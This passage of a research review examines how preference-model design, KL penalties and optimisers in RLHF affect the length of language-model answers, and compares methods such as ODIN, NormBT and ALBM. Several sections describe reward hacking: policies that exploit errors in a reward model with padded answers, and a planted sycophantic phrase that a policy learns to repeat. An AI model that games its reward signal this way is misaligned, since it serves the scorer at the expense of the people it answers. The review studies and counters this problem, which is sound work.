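| DNO, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| DNO, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 2,237 | 2,763 | 3,025 | 3,185 |
| DNO, Mistral-7B v0.1 | GPT-4o | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |
| Self-Rewarding, 70B model | The policy itself | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

When SPPO and iterative DPO used the same preference model, their response lengths ended within 26 characters of each other. Similarly, the response length of Zhang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry policies hardly depended on whether the objective was SPPO or GPO. The choice of objective made little difference to length in these runs, though it can matter a great deal in theory.

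Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) proposed Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) as a way to train on general preferences, but in practice it relies on ratings. In the version that Tsai and colleagues re-implemented, the policy writes five answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o supplies a sixth. GPT-4o then reads all six together and rates each from 0 to 6. Answers rated at least 5 become winners, usually paired with answers rated at least two points lower, and the policy learns from these pairs with the DPO loss.

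GPT-4o sees all the answers in a group at once, so its rating of one answer can depend on the others. But each answer gets a single number, so the pairs from one group cannot form a cycle. The growth in DNO's answers is therefore not evidence about general preference models. If anything, it shows that a policy can become extremely verbose without one. Mistral's answers grew to more than five times their original length, even though conciseness was one of the rating criteria. Tsai and colleagues report that Rosset and colleagues also saw answers at least double in length.

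The average overstates the length of a typical DNO answer. The Llama policy that ended at a mean of 3,786 characters had a median of 2,796. About 5 percent of its answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, which pulled the average up. Zhang and colleagues report only means, so the same could be true of their 3,249-character policy.

Several choices other than the preference model had large effects on DNO's length:

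- **The annotator.** With Llama 3.1 70B in place of GPT-4o, the Llama policy ended about 600 characters shorter.
- **The starting point.** When Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on highly rated answers before starting DNO, it ended at 2,030 characters instead of 7,506.
- **The choice of pairs.** In the configuration that produced 5,324 characters, always treating GPT-4o's answer as the winner over the policy's own brought the length down to 3,207.

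Length also depends on the number of training rounds. *RSPO* ran its replication of SPPO for nine rounds with PairRM fixed throughout. Length rose in every round, from 1,802 characters after the first to 3,402 after the ninth, while the length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2 percent in the third round and ended at 24.5 percent. The last round alone added 711 characters, which is similar to the jump in Zhang and colleagues' longest policy, so a sudden late increase isn't unique to GPM.

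*S-SPPO* reports that under Self-Rewarding, in which the policy judges its own answers, the answers grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters between the first and third rounds, while the raw win rate rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. Without a length-controlled win rate, it is hard to know how much of that gain came from length.

### The direction of the KL penalty

A KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Standard RLHF uses reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over answers sampled from the policy. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over answers sampled from the reference policy, so it becomes very large if the policy stops producing some of them.

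If the reference policy again writes long and short answers equally often, and the trained policy writes long ones 98 percent of the time, the reverse KL is 0.60 and the forward KL is 1.27. At 99.9 percent, the reverse KL is almost at its maximum of 0.69, but the forward KL is 2.76 and has no upper limit. A forward penalty should therefore do more to preserve the short answers.

*RSPO* adds each kind of penalty to SPPO, which has none of its own. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after three rounds with PairRM:

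| Penalty added to SPPO | Mean length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,066 | 38.8 |
| Forward KL, weight 0.01 | 1,998 | 36.8 |
| Forward KL, weight 0.1 | 1,948 | 36.6 |
| Reverse KL, weight 0.5 | 2,504 | 43.7 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 2,465 | 41.8 |

Forward KL made the answers slightly shorter, as expected. *RSPO* attributes this to forward KL's tendency to spread probability over everything the reference policy writes. The effect may be small partly because the method estimates the penalty from answers sampled from the current policy, reweighted toward the reference policy, with extreme values clipped to keep training stable. Answers that the policy no longer writes rarely appear in the sample, so the penalty is weaker in practice than the formula implies.

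The 438-character increase under reverse KL is more surprising, because a penalty for leaving the reference policy would normally restrain changes in length. In tests with Mistral-7B, length also increased as the reverse KL penalty became stronger. *RSPO* does not explain why. The penalty may have kept the policy from exploiting PairRM's errors, so that it learned more of what PairRM rewards reliably, including detail. The higher length-controlled win rate is consistent with this explanation, but the experiments do not test it.

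The effect also differs between policies. With Gemma-2-2B, reverse KL left the length almost unchanged, at 2,443 characters against 2,471 without a penalty. Its weight was 0.1 instead of 0.5, which may explain the weaker effect. With Mistral-7B, the best version of *RSPO* used both penalties and ended at 2,286 characters. Reducing the weight on forward KL from 0.1 to 0.01 raised this to 2,411 and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 35.4 to 32.2 percent.

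For Llama, adding the reverse penalty changed the length by 438 characters, and replacing the 8B Bradley-Terry model with GPM under SPPO changed it by 437. Someone comparing two studies that used different preference models and different penalties could therefore easily mistake an effect of the penalty for an effect of the preference model's form.

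## Length under scalar scores, ratings and pairwise judges

GPM led to longer answers than Bradley-Terry did, but it processes each answer separately. When researchers at Alibaba replaced a scalar model with a judge that processes both answers together, the policy's answers were much shorter.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two policies for creative writing, mainly in Chinese. Both started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had pretraining but no instruction tuning. One policy learned from a scalar model and the other from a pairwise generative judge, which scores both answers in a pair from 0 to 10. For comparison, the paper measured a model trained on example answers, without preference training.

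| Policy | Mean length | Of which explanation | In-house writing score | WritingBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the scalar model | 1,872 | 417 | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Trained against the pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 1,251 | 125 | 3.31 | 8.56 |

Jia and colleagues do not state the unit of length. "Explanation" means passages that praise the answer or explain how well it meets the request. If the total length includes these passages, they make up 22 percent of the scalar policy's writing and 4 percent of the pairwise policy's, and they account for 359 of the 580 units by which the scalar policy's answers are longer. Without them, the scalar policy's answers would still be 18 percent longer.

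The pairwise judge predicted human choices less accurately than the scalar model, so better prediction does not explain the shorter answers. On the team's own test of creative writing preferences, the judge agreed with people 57.5 percent of the time, against 64.7 percent for the scalar model. On everyday writing such as text messages and social media posts, the figures were 54.8 and 62.8 percent. A majority vote over eight critiques raised the judge's accuracy on creative writing only to 59.2 percent.

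### What else differed in Writing-Zero

The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 comparisons, of which 30,000 concerned writing. Jia and colleagues trained the judge on about 10,000 of those 30,000, keeping pairs in which the scalar model scored the chosen answer high and well above the rejected one. If the scalar model overvalued length, this filter would have favoured pairs that the longer answer won, so it probably didn't make the judge prefer brevity. Leaving out the 170,000 non-writing comparisons might have done so, if people wanted fuller answers on those tasks.

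The judge also had written instructions. Its prompt lists relevance as a criterion and gives an answer with some unnecessary information only 6 to 8 points out of 10 for it. A paragraph on why a poem suits the occasion is an obvious reason to deduct points. The scalar model could learn to penalize these paragraphs only from the labels. The judge's first training examples were critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may also have picked up some of that model's preferences.

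The optimisers differed too. The scalar policy used GRPO, and the pairwise policy used BRPO, which gives an answer +1 if it beats a reference answer drawn at random from the group and −1 otherwise. Suppose that in a group of 16, eight answers score 4, seven score 6, and one very long answer exploits an error in the preference model and scores 20. GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of 3.74 and each answer that scored 6 an advantage of only 0.03, so the policy learns almost entirely from the long one. If BRPO compares the group with an answer that scored 4, and the judge ranks the answers in the same order, the long answer and the seven that scored 6 all get +1. With any other reference answer, BRPO drops the prompt, because it discards groups in which nearly all the verdicts are the same. BRPO could therefore have limited runaway length even with a judge that favoured long answers.

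The most serious problem is that, according to Jia and colleagues, the scalar run's answers degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish, though this policy still had the highest WritingBench score in the table. Its mean length may therefore reflect the failed training run more than a scalar model's usual effect on style.

Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from the fine-tuned model. The pairwise policy scored higher on the in-house test (3.93 to 3.69), but the scalar policy scored slightly higher on WritingBench (8.77 to 8.68). This comparison is fairer, but the published lengths come from the runs that started from the base model.

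In the human evaluation, which covers the fairer comparison, people preferred the pairwise policy on 28 of 166 prompts and the scalar policy on 18, and called the other 120 ties. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur almost one time in five. The pairwise policy's advantage over the fine-tuned starting model was much clearer, with 47 wins, 13 losses and 106 ties.

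Three pairs of sample answers suggest that some difference in style remained. The scalar policy wrote four versions of a farewell card for a cat, and the pairwise policy wrote one. For a photo caption alluding to the film *Roman Holiday*, the scalar policy offered five options and the pairwise policy two. Both policies added notes on their design choices to these answers. The pairwise policy left the notes out only in the third example, a message to a heartbroken friend. Three published examples can't establish an average, but they show that extra length can come from offering more alternatives as well as from padding.

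### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Researchers can rarely compare rating regression with Bradley-Terry fairly, because the two normally learn from different datasets. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same answers. Annotators rated each of two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Removing pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner left 7,118 comparisons.

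Ratings and pairwise preferences mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength and direction of the preference. But comparisons can distinguish between answers with the same helpfulness rating. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in such pairs 45.5 percent of the time. Under the comparison guidelines, annotators were to penalise unnecessary verbosity and prefer the shorter answer if two tied in every other respect.

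With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the base, the best rating model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch were about equally accurate, scoring 93.0 and 92.7 percent on RewardBench. Pairwise models that read both answers scored 90.0 percent or less, and Wang and colleagues did not use them to train policies.

They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. If $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's lead in score and $m$ is the strength of the preference, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better, the losses are:

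$$\text{regular: } -\log\sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin version requires a larger score gap when the preference is strong. The scaled version instead multiplies the loss by up to three. When a much better answer scores only 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 in the standard version, 2.13 with the margin and 0.94 with scaling. Each version also has a DPO counterpart.

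The table shows the policies trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The lengths come from MT-Bench answers, and the length-controlled win rates come from AlpacaEval.

| Training method | Source of the preference signal | Mean length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1,729 | 38.1 |
| DPO, regular loss | Comparisons | 1,502 | 40.4 |
| DPO, margin loss | Comparisons | 1,497 | 41.1 |
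| DPO, scaled loss | Comparisons | 1,515 | 41.0 |
| DPO, regular loss | Ratings converted to comparisons | 1,609 | 32.6 |
| PPO | Rating model | 1,506 | 38.2 |
| PPO | Bradley-Terry model | 1,843 | 43.8 |
| REINFORCE | Bradley-Terry model | 2,200 | 57.6 |

The choice of loss made almost no difference to length. The three DPO policies trained on comparisons differ by at most 18 characters, even though the regular version used a KL coefficient ten times as large as the other two. All three losses fit a single score to each answer, so this result is only weak evidence about models that can represent other patterns of preference.

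The kind of label mattered more. When Wang and colleagues derived the comparisons from the helpfulness ratings, the regular DPO policy wrote 107 more characters per answer. This may be partly because equal ratings don't reflect the rule that favours the shorter answer in a tie. The conversion also changes which pairs the policy learns from, since a pair with equal ratings has no winner.

The PPO results show a large difference in length but do not isolate the effect of the preference model's form. The policy trained against the Bradley-Terry model wrote 337 characters more than the one trained against the rating model. But the rating model was older, with Llama 3 70B as its base, and scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, against 94.1 for the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry policy also had two rounds of PPO, while the other had one. The Bradley-Terry model was not a pure example of its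 form either, because Wang and colleagues initialised it from a rating model, trained it on the comparisons, and then pushed its weights further in the direction that this training had moved them.

Reward scale could also have contributed. The Bradley-Terry model's scores for RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, while a rating model's predictions usually stay between 0 and 4. The two PPO runs used similar KL coefficients, so unless Wang and colleagues rescaled the rewards, the penalty would have restrained the Bradley-Terry policy much less.

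Changing the optimiser had about as large an effect. REINFORCE compares an answer's reward with the average for the other answers sampled for the same prompt, whereas PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. With the same Bradley-Terry model, REINFORCE produced answers 357 characters longer than PPO did. It also reached higher rewards, so it probably moved the policy further in a direction the preference model already favoured. The length-controlled win rate rose by almost 14 points, which suggests that much of the added text was useful to the judge.

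DPO shortened the answers by about 13 percent, while REINFORCE lengthened them by 27 percent, even though both policies started from the same model and learned, directly or through a preference model, from the same comparisons. The preference model used with REINFORCE had also learned from the ratings. One possible reason for the difference is that DPO learns only from answers already in the dataset. REINFORCE samples new answers, and these can be longer than those the annotators compared and receive high scores from the preference model.

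### Two pairwise judges, different lengths

Length can also change when the form stays pairwise. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two pairwise generative judges from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first judge earned a reward for naming the answer people preferred. The second earned an extra reward if its critique also made the same main points as one written by a person. Most of the training data had no human critiques, so an auxiliary model estimated the extra reward for those examples.

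The critique is rewarded because a judge choosing between two options can easily be right for the wrong reason. On a set of human comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26 percent of cases where its verdict was correct. RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained only on verdicts, did so in 44 percent. In one example, a judge picks the better answer about the French Revolution for its "comprehensive approach", without noticing that the other answer contains historical errors.

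A separate policy was trained against each judge, with the same starting model, prompts and optimiser, and a tournament turned the judge's verdicts into scores. The policy trained against the second judge wrote shorter answers. Averaged over four evaluation judges, it won 52 percent of comparisons with the other policy, lost 39 percent and tied the rest.

In its critiques, the judge trained only on verdicts used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed" more often, while the other judge more often used "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated". A judge that favors comprehensiveness will tend to reward length, and one that focuses on errors is less likely to. This evidence is only suggestive, because the words in a critique may not reflect what determined the verdict. The second judge was also about two percentage points more accurate on average across seven test sets, so the policy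 trained with it may have learned less from mistaken verdicts of any kind.

This experiment is better controlled than *Writing-Zero*, and its result counts against the simple claim that pairwise judging keeps answers short. Both judges compared answers side by side, and changing the reward used to train them was enough on its own to change the length of the policy's answers.

### Judges that read one answer

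Song and colleagues trained a generative judge from comparisons, but it scores one answer at a time. For each training pair, they sample four critiques of the chosen answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score. They reward a critique of the chosen answer if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and a critique of the rejected answer if its score is below the chosen answer's average.

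Song and colleagues compared this judge with other forms, all built on Qwen3-32B and trained on the same 21,000 or so human comparisons.

| Preference model | Reads | RM-Bench accuracy (%) | JudgeBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, squared-error loss | one answer | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | one answer | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Generative judge that scores | one answer | 79.6 | 74.6 |
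| Generative judge that compares | both answers | 84.3 | 71.1 |

RM-Bench is the more relevant benchmark because it tests whether a model can detect small differences in content and ignore differences in style. The comparing judge led the scoring judge on it by 4.7 points, which is some evidence that reading both answers helps. But the scoring judge beat the Bradley-Terry model by 5.3 points, although both read only one answer. So part of any improvement in *Writing-Zero*, which replaced a scalar model with a generative judge, could have come from generating a judgment rather than from comparing answers. The scoring judge also led the comparing judge on JudgeBench, which consists of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

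The written critique may contribute less than these figures suggest. When Song and colleagues trained a smaller scoring judge to output only a number, its accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 77.9 to 76.8 percent. The judge's instructions may also have helped. Both the full and number-only prompts tell the judge not to let length bias its judgment and describe a slightly verbose answer as good instead of excellent.

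Song and colleagues also trained the same policy on the same prompts with four different preference models: a Bradley-Terry model, two pairwise judges and their own scoring judge. The scoring judge raised the policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, from 47.9 to 54.0 percent, a larger gain than the Bradley-Terry model or one of the pairwise judges produced. When it averaged four scores per answer, which took about as much compute as the pairwise judges, accuracy reached 56.6 percent, higher than with either pairwise judge. The four preference models had different training data, and accuracy on exam questions is weak evidence of how long a policy's ordinary answers become.

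### Does reading answers side by side restrain length?

The usual argument for pairwise judging is that differences are easier to assess by comparing answers than by giving each an absolute grade. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *UniCreative* that pairwise judging reduces the verbosity bias common in scalar models. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Writing-RL* that grading single answers distinguishes poorly between them and gives variable scores, while comparing them with a good reference text picks up subtle differences.

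A pairwise judge could restrain length in some cases because it compares the two answers directly. Suppose two answers about exercise explain the same three benefits, and one adds a paragraph on the history of gyms. The comparison makes it easy to recognize that the shorter answer already covers everything the user asked for. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so it cannot make that comparison, although it can still learn that answers with digressions usually lose.

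Pairwise comparison can also make answers longer, because a relative preference has no natural stopping point. Suppose a judge always prefers an answer that is 10 percent longer than its rival, and the rival comes from the current policy. If each training step lengthens the policy's answers by 10 percent, they are 2.6 times as long after ten steps. A rating scale limits this growth because it has a maximum score. A pairwise judge can also learn to stop favoring longer answers, but only if its preference depends on how long both answers already are.

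A judge that must pick a winner between similar answers may also reward length or layout. When a scoring judge gives both answers the same score, length can't decide the result. Song and colleagues' scoring judge did this in 8.2 percent of test pairs, or 2.3 percent when two scores were averaged for each answer. The 2025 paper *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found that irrelevant but attractive features changed pairwise verdicts more often than absolute scores.

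Wei and colleagues added length penalties to the reward from their pairwise judge because they observed that reinforcement learning tends to make short pieces too long and long pieces too short. They penalized both errors. Winning a comparison scores +2 and losing scores −2, while the length penalty can reach 5. A greeting that wins but runs far over the limit therefore scores −3, below a losing greeting of acceptable length. A policy trained this way may well write concisely, but its length would be poor evidence about the effect of pairwise judging.

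Two pairwise systems with the same judge could also produce different lengths if they compare the policy's answer with different texts. Lei and colleagues use texts by other strong models and move to a better one each time the policy wins. If these texts are long, the policy may have to write at length to win. *Writing-Zero* instead always compares the policy's answer with another of the policy's own. Lei and colleagues also always place the policy's answer second, so that it has to win despite the tendency of language-model judges to favour the first.

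None of these experiments isolates how the policy's length depends on whether the judge reads one answer or two. Song and colleagues' two 32-billion-parameter judges would be a good starting point, since they share a base model and training data. The remaining step would be to train the same policy against each judge, with similar instructions on length and the same method of converting verdicts into rewards.

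## Scalar models redesigned to separate length from quality

Controlled comparisons are easier to run within the scalar family. Researchers can keep the human preference data fixed, change only the scalar model's last layer or loss, and measure the answers of a policy trained against it. If those answers become shorter without becoming worse, the data alone did not determine their length.

### Why the ordinary loss learns length

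The Bradley-Terry loss rewards any feature that predicts the winner, and length often does. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six scalar models on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked, and tested them with both right and wrong prompts. On average, the models picked the human favourite 60.1 percent of the time with the right prompts, 61.6 percent when the words "empty prompt" replaced every prompt, and 60.6 percent when the prompts were randomly swapped. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 59.8 percent. Some of the models' accuracy could come from other qualities that need no prompt, such as fluency, but the scores they gave answers also rose almost linearly with length.

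The size of the training updates may add to the problem. A scalar model turns the prompt and answer into a long vector $h$, its internal representation, and a last layer with weights $u$ turns that vector into a score, $r = u^\top h + b$. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, worked out how strongly one comparison changes the last layer:

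$$\|\nabla_u \mathcal{L}\| = \big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_w - h_l\|, \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The first factor is the prediction error, which ought to drive learning. The second is the distance between the two representations, which does not depend on whether the model ranked the pair correctly. For the rest of the network, the derivation gives only an upper limit of the same form, but among pairs with the same prediction error, the measured gradients also grew with distance.

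Suppose the representations of two answers are 10 units apart and the model scores the better answer 1 point higher. In a second pair, the answers differ by one wrong line of code, their representations are 2 units apart, and the model scores the worse answer 1 point higher. The update is 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 for the first pair, which the model ranks correctly, and 0.73 × 2 ≈ 1.5 for the second, which it ranks incorrectly.

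This could favour surface traits, since a long list and a short paragraph probably lie further apart than two versions of the same proof. But pairs in which one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies were also far apart, so a large distance doesn't always mean a superficial difference.

The remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\mu}{\|h_w - h_l\|}\,\log \sigma(d)$$

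Here $\mu$ is a running average of the distances, which keeps the overall size of the updates stable. NormBT does not change the preference data. Across two base models and two datasets, it raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions by 3 to 8 points.

RM-Bench's hard test pairs a plain correct answer with a wrong one in a more elaborate style, and its easy test does the reverse. NormBT raised hard accuracy from 29.5 to 32.5 percent and lowered easy accuracy from 84.6 to 83.8 percent, which is consistent with the model relying slightly less on style. Xie and colleagues also used the model to pick the best of many sampled answers, but they did not train a policy or measure length, so NormBT's effect on a policy's length is unknown.

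### Taking length out of the score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a scalar model two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to their sum, so together they have to predict the human choices. A second loss pushes length into one output and out of the other:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of answers and $L$ is the number of tokens. A third loss keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles. After training, the developer discards $r^L$ and trains the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

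ODIN and the ordinary model learned from the same 22,065 OpenAssistant comparisons. With ODIN, the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Even so, the quality score matched people's choices 82.4 percent of the time when they had chosen the longer answer and 45.4 percent when they had chosen the shorter one.

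Part of that gap may reflect real quality, but the correlation penalty can also miss a preference for longer answers. It measures correlation across answers to different prompts, whereas people compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 tokens to one prompt score 1 and 2, and answers of 300 and 400 tokens to another score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length is zero, even though the longer answer to each prompt scores higher.

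Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different optimiser settings and compared the best win score at each average length. The policies trained with ODIN scored higher at every length from 210 tokens up (the starting model averaged 220), even though the policies trained with the ordinary model received extra tuning, including length penalties. In a small human study of policies matched for length, people also preferred the ODIN policies. Both comparisons measure quality at a given length, rather than whether ODIN produces shorter answers at a given setting.

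A correlation penalty only removes straight-line relationships. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero although length determines the score completely. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore fit a curve. They first train an ordinary scalar model, then train a small network $f$ to predict its scores from length alone. In the last stage they alternate between refitting $f$ and training the scalar model with the loss

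$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} + \big|\rho\big(r, f(L)\big)\big|$$

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. So an ordinary scalar model can learn that extra length stops helping.

All the scalar models in this experiment learned from the same 30,000 comparisons. Each then relabelled the same 8,000 pairs of answers, and a policy learned from those labels through DPO with identical settings. The policies' training therefore differed only in which answer of each pair was labelled the winner. The table shows AlpacaEval results against the fine-tuned starting model.

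| Preference model | Length, Qwen2.5-7B (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Length, Gemma2-9B (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 254 | 58.6 | 267 | 57.4 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 227 | 57.7 | 250 | 57.8 |
| ODIN | 244 | 58.9 | 214 | 58.0 |
| Fitted curve | 174 | 62.2 | 189 | 59.5 |

The fitted curve shortened answers by about 30 percent with both base models. Raw win rates also rose, from 61.7 to 67.3 percent with one and from 59.8 to 61.6 percent with the other, so the improvement does not depend on the length correction. Each setting seems to have been run only once, but the results were in the same direction for both base models.

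Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter condition than zero correlation. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise any difference between the bins' distributions of scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they match. The aim is counterfactual invariance, a causal property that holds if a score would stay the same when only the answer's length changed. Matching distributions are necessary for this but do not guarantee it.

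The ordinary and regularised models used the same comparisons from the Alpaca data. In plots of win score against length, the regularised models do better than an ordinary model with a length penalty, but the paper gives no table of average lengths, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

A second experiment in the same paper gives a clearer result for another surface trait. Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer in about 80 percent of pairs and of the rejected answer in the rest. With the ordinary scalar model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 93 percent of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 63 percent, and to 20 percent when it compared chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. The separate comparison probably worked better because answers with the phrase were correct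 more often, so forcing equal scores overall conflicts with ranking the pairs correctly.

### Keeping length where the prompt calls for it

A score with no trace of length also loses the cases in which people had good reason to want a longer answer. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep both of ODIN's outputs and let a third one, $g(x)$, set the weight of length from the prompt alone:

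$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

Suppose a long answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2.0, and a short answer has 1.3 and 1.0. ODIN prefers the short answer because it compares only quality scores. ALBM adds $g$ times the length score to the quality score. If $g$ is 0.5, as it might be for a request to explain something in depth, the long answer wins by 2.0 to 1.8. If $g$ is 0.1, the short answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2.

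Bu and colleagues come close to a matched comparison. They used the same base model and WebGPT comparisons for the ordinary preference model, ODIN and ALBM, and normalised the scores. They trained each policy by PPO with the same KL coefficient and compared the policies at the same training step. They also tested an ordinary model on data balanced for length. For the win rates below, GPT-4o judged each policy against the one trained with the ordinary model.

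| Policy | Mean answer length | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 198 | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 261 | – | – | – |
| ODIN | 206 | 28 | 41 | 31 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
| Ordinary model, length-balanced data | 125 | 25 | 30 | 45 |

ODIN removed most of the growth in length with little loss of quality. ALBM removed about half of it and probably improved quality slightly, although the paper does not report how many prompts the judge compared. Changing the data shortened the answers far more than either redesign did, but it also made them worse.

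The evidence that ALBM adapts to the question is weaker. Bu and colleagues call a prompt "length-sensitive" if people chose the longer of its two answers and "length-neutral" if they chose the shorter. That label depends on which two answers were compared, so the same question could fall into either group. Better evidence comes from four Reddit topics, where ALBM's reliance on length followed the human pattern more closely than ODIN's did.

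Cai and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR 2026, take a different approach and compare two prompts for the same answer. They take a chosen answer $y_w$ and add a length limit to its prompt that the answer breaks, giving $x_1$. The model should then score the answer higher under the original prompt. They also take a rejected answer $y_l$ and add a limit that it meets, giving $x_2$, under which it should score higher than before. This response-conditioned Bradley-Terry loss is

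$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x_1,y_w)\big) - \lambda \log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The same answer appears on both sides of each comparison, so a general preference for long answers cannot help the model predict the winner. The model has to check the answer's length against the instruction. It also trains on the original comparisons with the ordinary loss.

In this case, the preference data changed but the structure of the scalar model stayed the same. The new pairs roughly double the training set. They require no new human labels, but they contain information about length that the original labels lacked.

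A small Qwen2 policy trained with PPO gave answers 54 percent shorter with the redesigned preference model than with the ordinary one, whether the preference model had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Its win rate against the starting model rose from 38 to 44 percent with the smaller preference model and from 40 to 49 percent with the larger. A DPO version shortened the answers of all four policies tested, by 13 to 60 percent, and also raised their win rates.

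### A constraint that does not mention length

The designs that shortened answers in these experiments all give the training process information about length. A constraint on the scores themselves does not. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that as Bradley-Terry training continues, the representations of chosen and rejected answers move further apart and their sizes vary more. They blame this for extreme, unreliable scores on unfamiliar text. Their remedy adds the squared average of all the scores in a batch $B$:

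$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w}) + r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big]\right)^2$$

This constraint keeps the average score near zero but does not limit the spread, since scores of −100 and 100 average to zero and would incur no penalty. The gradient given in the paper is for a different penalty, on the square of each score, which would limit the spread directly. In practice, the sizes of the representations still varied less with the constraint.

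Hong and colleagues report in their abstract that AlpacaEval answers became 40 percent shorter while the win rate rose by 7 percent. This would be the best evidence that a general change to the loss affects style, but the comparison is not fully matched. They trained the constrained model themselves and compared it with a Bradley-Terry model released by the company Skywork. Both were trained on the same 80,000 comparisons, but other training choices may have differed. Smaller scores would also give the KL penalty more weight at the same beta, so the policy may have moved less from the reference policy.

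In a smaller experiment, they trained both kinds of model themselves, using the same data and base model. They tracked the policies' scores under a third preference model. The scores kept rising when the constraint was used and levelled off when it was not. They did not compare answer lengths in this experiment.

The preference models' own results do suggest that style influences their scores less. With the strongest constraint, accuracy rose from 47.8 to 55.7 percent on RM-Bench's hard test and fell from 88.4 to 81.9 percent on the easy test, leaving the overall score unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model here is again Skywork's. When Xie and colleagues applied the constraint to a 2-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on RewardBench did not improve.

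### Is this an effect of form?

The table compares each design with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

| Design | Same preference data | Uses length in training | Change in the policy's answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBT | yes | no | not measured |
| ODIN | yes | yes | −4% to −49% |
| Fitted curve | yes | yes | −29% and −31% |
| Causal regularisation | yes | yes | plotted only |
| ALBM | yes | yes | −13% |
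| Response-conditioned loss | no, about twice as many pairs | yes | −13% to −60% |
| Zero-average constraint | yes, but separately trained models | no | −40% |

ODIN shortened answers by 4 and 20 percent in Zhao and colleagues' DPO runs, by 21 percent in Bu and colleagues' paper, and by 44 and 49 percent in Cai and colleagues' PPO runs. The effect of the same redesign can therefore vary widely with the data, the base model and the optimiser.

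The fitted curve and ALBM are the best evidence that the preference model causally affects the length of the policy's answers. Each shortened the answers using the same human comparisons, and quality held steady or improved. Several scalar models can therefore predict people's choices about equally well while rewarding length very differently.

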